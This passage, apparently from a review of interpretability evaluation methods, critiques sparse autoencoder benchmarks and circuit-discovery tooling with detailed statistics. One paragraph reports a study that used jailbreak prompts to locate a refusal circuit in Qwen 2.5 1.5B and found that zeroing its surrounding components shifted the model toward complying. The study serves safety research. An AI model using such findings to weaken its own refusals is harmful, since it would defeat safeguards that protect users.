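A match can still be accidental. If most spotted birds in the photographs sit on branches, a latent for branches will match the label "spotted". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted, or a street scene that loses its car. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand. Their score is

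TAPAScore = average change in the latents for the added attribute − average change in the latents for the removed one

Each change is +1 if the matched latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. Suppose the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. In the branch example, the latents wouldn't change, because the branch stays the same.

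The score dropped to nearly zero for an SAE with random weights, so the score passes the negative control that Shi and colleagues recommend. Three existing measures did not reliably pass it, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edited images. This was clearest for TopK SAEs on birds. On everyday scenes, the match with labels barely predicted the response to edits, and matching by single latents correlated negatively with it. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries for this reason, although the largest they tried had only 4,096 latents.

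These tests have a more secure standard than an inferred circuit, because anyone can see whether a breast is spotted. However, they only show that a latent responds to a property of the image. They don't test how changing the latent affects the vision model. An SAE could score well by tracking properties that people notice and the model ignores, and score worse for finding concepts that nobody labelled. Klotz and colleagues accept that the results can be no better than the labels.

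### Whether toolkits widen the range of tasks

New software has made it easier to search language models for circuits outside the usual tasks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that their company, Lexsi Labs, released in July 2026. It includes 13 discovery methods and 16 built-in tasks, 15 of which support discovery. Users can add a task by providing a spreadsheet of examples and a template that turns each row into a prompt.

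The library can also write the partner prompts, for example by replacing a named person with another, and two of its discovery methods need no partners at all. These features remove much of the manual work, but many of the old restrictions remain. Attribution patching still needs the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, and the library checks that each answer is a single token. Seth and colleagues warn that prompts about safety may contain nothing for the library to replace automatically. The library makes it easy to study more questions with short answers, but not long answers or open-ended decisions, which IOI also leaves out.

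One of their examples goes beyond the standard tasks. From 334 prompts about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, the library kept 265 usable pairs and searched for the circuit that makes Qwen 2.5 1.5B refuse harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with those from the partner prompts, the circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse. When they set those activations to zero instead, the measure fell below its level for harmless requests, which suggests that the model leaned towards complying. Both tests used the same circuit, which already included 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLPs. Nobody knows the true refusal circuit, so the researchers have no reference for deciding between the two results.

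Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small and compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each with 15 of the published heads. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients recovered 60% of the heads. Contextual decomposition recovered none, although its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. Seth and colleagues present this as a faithful circuit that differs from the published one. But their settings keep about 70% of the model's components, and the comparison covers only the top 15, so the larger circuit that earned the high scores may well include some of the published heads.

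Seth and colleagues also found that faithfulness can be a poor predictor of how useful a circuit is. When they used ten different rankings to remove 30% of Llama 3.2 3B, the rankings with higher faithfulness scores tended to leave the model less accurate at answering yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model and one task, and they caution against generalizing from it. Their toolkit lets researchers search for circuits on more tasks, but it does not supply correct circuits for the new tasks.

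## Whether results on synthetic data carry over to language models

Results on synthetic activations would be far more useful if they predicted how SAEs behave on language models. But researchers have to judge SAEs on language models by indirect scores, often called proxies, so any comparison with synthetic results also depends on how good the proxies are.

### SAEBench and its proxy scores

The standard collection of proxies is SAEBench, a software package with eight tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied it to more than 200 SAEs that they had trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Language models have no rulebook like the one that Karvonen's earlier study of chess and Othello models could use, so each test measures something that a good SAE ought to do:

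- Loss recovered: how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.
- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a latent after reading texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.
- Sparse probing: how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from only the one, two or five most relevant latents.
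- RAVEL: whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves the others alone.
- Absorption: how often the main latents for a word's first letter fail to fire because other latents have taken over.
- Unlearning: whether suppressing certain latents removes the model's knowledge of biology without harming the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP): whether a small group of latents contains all of one concept and little of any other.

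Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue. Suppose its training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, so it can tell the professions apart by gender. The evaluator sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on texts where gender and profession are unrelated. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced texts reaches 90%, the score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

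TPP uses one classifier for each of several professions. If switching off the latents most important for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2 on average, the score is 0.18.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at L0 values between 40 and 200, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. But their advantage on SCR appeared only on Gemma 2 2B, not on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Pythia represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and base their main comparisons on Gemma. Whatever the reason, a single synthetic ranking of SAE designs cannot predict the results on both language models if the two rank the designs differently.

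### Five patterns that recur

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly because they found the SAEBench scores too noisy to reveal small improvements. They argue that results on their synthetic data transfer to language models, because five patterns already known from language-model SAEs also appear there:

- Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.
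- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases the latents' recall and lowers their precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

A shared pattern is good evidence that the data are realistic only if unrealistic data would probably not have produced it. Most detectors that fire more often catch more true cases and also raise more false alarms, so the trade-off between precision and recall should appear in almost any data. A probe trained on labels should usually beat a latent learned without them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are also similar, since both in effect apply a threshold to each latent, but their equal performance depended on the training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted some of JumpReLU's settings to suit the synthetic data, and when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, JumpReLU performed much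 better than BatchTopK at the lower of two L0 values.

The patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative, because they concern which designs do well and because the design that does better on reconstruction does worse on latent quality. Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction is still unsurprising because it searches so thoroughly, and only its poor latents needed a special explanation.

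Matryoshka SAEs learn general features first, so they may have done well partly because the synthetic data contained many hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged two thirds of their features in hierarchies because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with them. They also tried a deeper hierarchy but didn't test data without hierarchies, so nobody knows whether Matryoshka SAEs would still have performed best on it.

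Building a known cause of a failure into synthetic data is a reasonable way to study that failure, and real text does contain nested concepts. If the same failure then appears in the synthetic data, the built-in cause is enough to produce it, but this isn't evidence that the rest of the generator resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that "most" previously observed phenomena recur, but they list only the ones that do, which makes the claim hard to weigh because five matches out of six would be much better evidence than five out of twenty.

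### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the proxies themselves, by checking whether scores fall when an SAE can't learn properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and held one part at or near random values, in three ways:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use each one and how strongly.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each latent. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
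- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

They chose the soft-frozen version after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. They suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

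Their summary reports that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. No single version achieved all three. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
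|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL but was clearly worse at probing. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on one-latent probing but did badly on RAVEL. The summary uses the best version for each score, which makes the random SAEs look stronger than any one of them was.

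The trained SAEs also did better in the statistical tests than the word "match" suggests. Across both models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs of each kind, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs performed equally well.

The RAVEL comparisons on Llama and at a later layer of Gemma provide little evidence about whether the random versions can match trained SAEs, because the trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that did nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the random versions between 0.48 and 0.52.

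#### What the scores measure

Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. That is the encoder's job, and the encoder is fully trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* confirms that these scores ignore the decoder. David Chanin, who wrote it and had co-designed SynthSAEBench, took a public SAE for Gemma and shuffled its directions, so that every latent wrote along a direction belonging to another. He also tested an SAE with random weights throughout, matched to the public one for sparsity:

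| SAE | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not change the probing or interpretability scores, so a good result on either is no evidence that an SAE has the right directions. Freezing the encoder at random values is the fairer test of these two scores, and the trained SAE had a clearer lead in that test. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's average was 0.90.

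RAVEL does use the directions, and shuffling them ruined the score. But the soft-frozen SAE did as well on RAVEL as the trained one, probably because shuffling separates each direction from the encoder weights trained with it, while a frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to adapt. If so, RAVEL measures how well the encoder and decoder work together, which they can do without using the model's own features.

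The random-weight SAE scored below the trained one on every test, although for TPP the gap was only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score. This doesn't contradict Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs were only partly random. But the random-weight SAE's score is a more useful baseline for their probing results than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With five latents, it reached 0.744, while their soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder versions scored 0.72 and 0.73. The two studies used different datasets and dictionary sizes, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that these two versions did no better on five-latent probing than a completely random SAE.

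The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a soft-frozen latent's random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, and training can move the latent until its cosine with that feature is about 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions, one for each latent in these SAEs, would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, but it can still learn a good part of the feature.

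This freedom doesn't fully explain the scores. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which caps the possible cosine with a feature at about 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. An SAE can evidently score well on these tests with directions that are mostly random.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score. This is a sensible control, because if a new design scores no better than the random versions, the scores don't show that its learning helped.

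Their conclusion that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact is weaker, because it relies on the same scores they had just found could not confirm that an SAE had recovered the features. Even a TopK SAE that had found every feature in Gemma might not have scored much better than its partly random versions.

### Testing the proxies on SAEs of known quality

In May 2026, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether better SAEs get higher SAEBench scores. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, with five designs at seven L0 values each, and wrote synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests.

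A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether features 17 and 1,098 both are. The combinations stand in for concepts that a model might represent with several features, such as the letter L, with separate features for capital and lowercase. In TPP, four sibling features replace the four professions, and in SCR, two features that can fire together replace profession and gender.

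Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how well the SAE's directions match the planted ones. A value of 1 means that the score puts the SAEs in the same order as MCC, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order:

| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | +0.70, +0.76, +0.49 |
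| Sparse probing, combinations | 1, 4, 16 | +0.48, +0.68, +0.87 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the only test with a clearly positive correlation at every setting. Its correlation with MCC was also weak or negative, as it should be, on features too rare for an SAE of this size to learn. But probing the same SAEs for single features with 16 latents gave almost all of them an accuracy above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so that version of the test can't separate the better SAEs from the worse ones.

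Its correlation with F1, the score for firing on the right inputs, was lower and in one case negative (−0.22 for single features with 16 latents). Chanin counted a proxy as successful if it followed either MCC or F1. This criterion is lenient here because MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 increases, while F1 falls for four of the five designs. A score that rose with L0 could therefore correlate with MCC without measuring quality. Probing for combinations correlated positively with both MCC and F1, which is harder to explain by a rise with L0 alone.

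MCC is also an incomplete standard for this purpose because it doesn't depend on which latent each direction belongs to. If an SAE's directions were shuffled among its latents, its MCC and probing score would stay the same, but its reconstructions would be useless.

#### How bad is spurious correlation removal?

At the usual setting, which switches off ten latents, the "perfect oracle" built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although none of them should beat it. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so switching off ten also removes other latents, some of which may help detect the intended feature. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents would not have this problem.

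The correlation of −0.64 comes from switching off 500 latents, or 12% of the dictionary. At the usual setting the correlation was +0.65, close to the +0.70 for single features with one-latent probing. The result for 500 latents is a good reason not to use that setting, but it is weaker evidence about SCR with ten latents.

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench to see whether the findings depend on the generator. With ten latents, SCR's correlation with MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. He considers this range far too wide to come from chance variation in the tasks.

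However, each of these correlations rests on only five trained SAEs and one random draw of tasks. With five SAEs, swapping one neighbouring pair in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, and another set of five could easily have given quite different values. The change from +0.90 to −0.10 suggests that SCR may depend on the data, but it does not reliably measure how much.

Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL, two of the most widely used proxies, this way. Automated interpretability needs text for a language model to describe, and synthetic data contains no text. RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change, and a synthetic data generator doesn't answer questions. Synthetic data therefore can't be used to check the scores on which Korznikov and colleagues found the closest match between partly random and trained SAEs.

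### The same proxies on Gemma

A proxy should also give the same SAE nearly the same score each time. Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two SAEs must be to be statistically reliable when each is tested once:

Smallest reliable difference = 3.93 × standard deviation over the five runs

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
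|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, original 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Using 113 datasets instead of five and training the probes more carefully made sparse probing about nine times more precise. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

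These figures help to interpret the near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues reported. Their best random version scored 0.03 below the trained SAE on one-latent probing with five datasets, a gap too small to detect reliably by comparing two single runs. They averaged three runs and still found no significant difference. Their interpretability scores came from a single run on 200 latents per SAE. When Chanin also used 200 latents, the scores varied enough that only a gap of about 0.04 or more would be reliable, so a gap of 0.03 could be real or noise.

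Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the four versions. Four of these were basic measurements, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and the larger probing test with one latent and with five. On average, different scores ranked the four versions almost independently. Researchers often use SAEBench to compare designs that are about this similar.

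#### Where synthetic data and Gemma disagree

Chanin also followed four quite different SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text. He expected a valid quality score to rise during training. Combined with the synthetic results, this gives two checks on the same proxies:

| Score | Correlation with MCC on synthetic data | Trend during training on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Positive | Rises for all four SAEs |
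| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | Falls for two of the four |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | Falls for all four |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | Rises for all four |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | Falls for all four |

The checks agree on sparse probing and on SCR with 500 latents. They disagree on TPP, where the synthetic results favour switching off 500 latents and the training results favour switching off ten. Chanin takes the failures together as a reason to avoid TPP altogether, but if the synthetic check were a reliable guide to Gemma, the two sets of results should agree on TPP.

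One explanation is that the same number of latents is a much larger share of a synthetic SAE. Five hundred latents are 12% of a synthetic SAE but only 1.5% of a Gemma SAE, which had 32,768. Another is that the training check assumes SAEs separate concepts better as they train, which is doubtful. Absorption can lower the loss that training minimizes, so an SAE might reconstruct better over time while separating concepts less cleanly. A falling TPP or SCR score could then be correct. Researchers could help settle this by tracking MCC and the proxies together while an SAE trains on synthetic data.

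The synthetic data and SAEBench have also each been judged partly by the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their synthetic data realistic partly because Matryoshka SAEs do well on it, as they do on SAEBench. But Matryoshka SAEs led on five SAEBench tests, and Chanin now advises against two of them, SCR and TPP, partly because of how they behave on the synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on the other three (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing), so the pattern may well be real, but fewer of the original tests support it. Chanin accepts that even a proxy that passes all his checks might be wrong on a language model.

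### What a direct test would require

A direct test would rank several SAE designs by how well they recover planted features, fix that ranking in advance, and then check whether the same designs do best on language models. None of the three studies did this. The closest equivalent for circuits is Gupta and colleagues' comparison of their constructed networks with ordinary ones trained on the same small tasks.

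Five designs can be ranked in only 120 orders, and two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more in about 4% of cases. With so few designs, only nearly perfect agreement would be convincing. Researchers would also need a rule for choosing training settings that applies equally to both kinds of data, since settings may explain why two teams ranked Matryoshka first and last on the same benchmark. Finally, they would need several language models, because the agreement between Gemma and Pythia would show how much agreement to expect from a synthetic test.

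The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of success on the language model that would detect wrong directions. Sparse probing passed the most checks but does not test directions. Researchers could compare an SAE's directions with those of supervised probes for the few features whose presence anyone can verify, such as the first letter of a word. That would cover only a tiny part of what the model represents, and a probe's direction may not be the one the model uses.

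An experiment that needs less compute would connect the work on random SAEs with the work on SAEs of known quality. Korznikov and colleagues report results for their partly random SAEs only on real activations, and Chanin trained all 35 of his synthetic-data SAEs normally. Someone could train SAEs with frozen decoders on SynthSAEBench, where each takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. Their MCC would be low because their directions are random. If their probing scores stayed high, the correlation Chanin found would hold only among normally trained SAEs, and sparse probing would not show whether an SAE had learned the right directions.

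Synthetic data can also produce predictions that its designers didn't build in. For example, if language models behave like SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit's advantage in reconstruction should be larger in models whose features are more crowded. Researchers can't measure that crowding directly, but they could compare models of different widths trained on the same text. If the prediction held, it would be stronger evidence that synthetic results carry over than another match with a pattern the designers already knew.

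Research on absorption includes one small test of this kind, and the result was disappointing. Tying the encoder to the decoder prevented absorption on the first planted features but not on Gemma.
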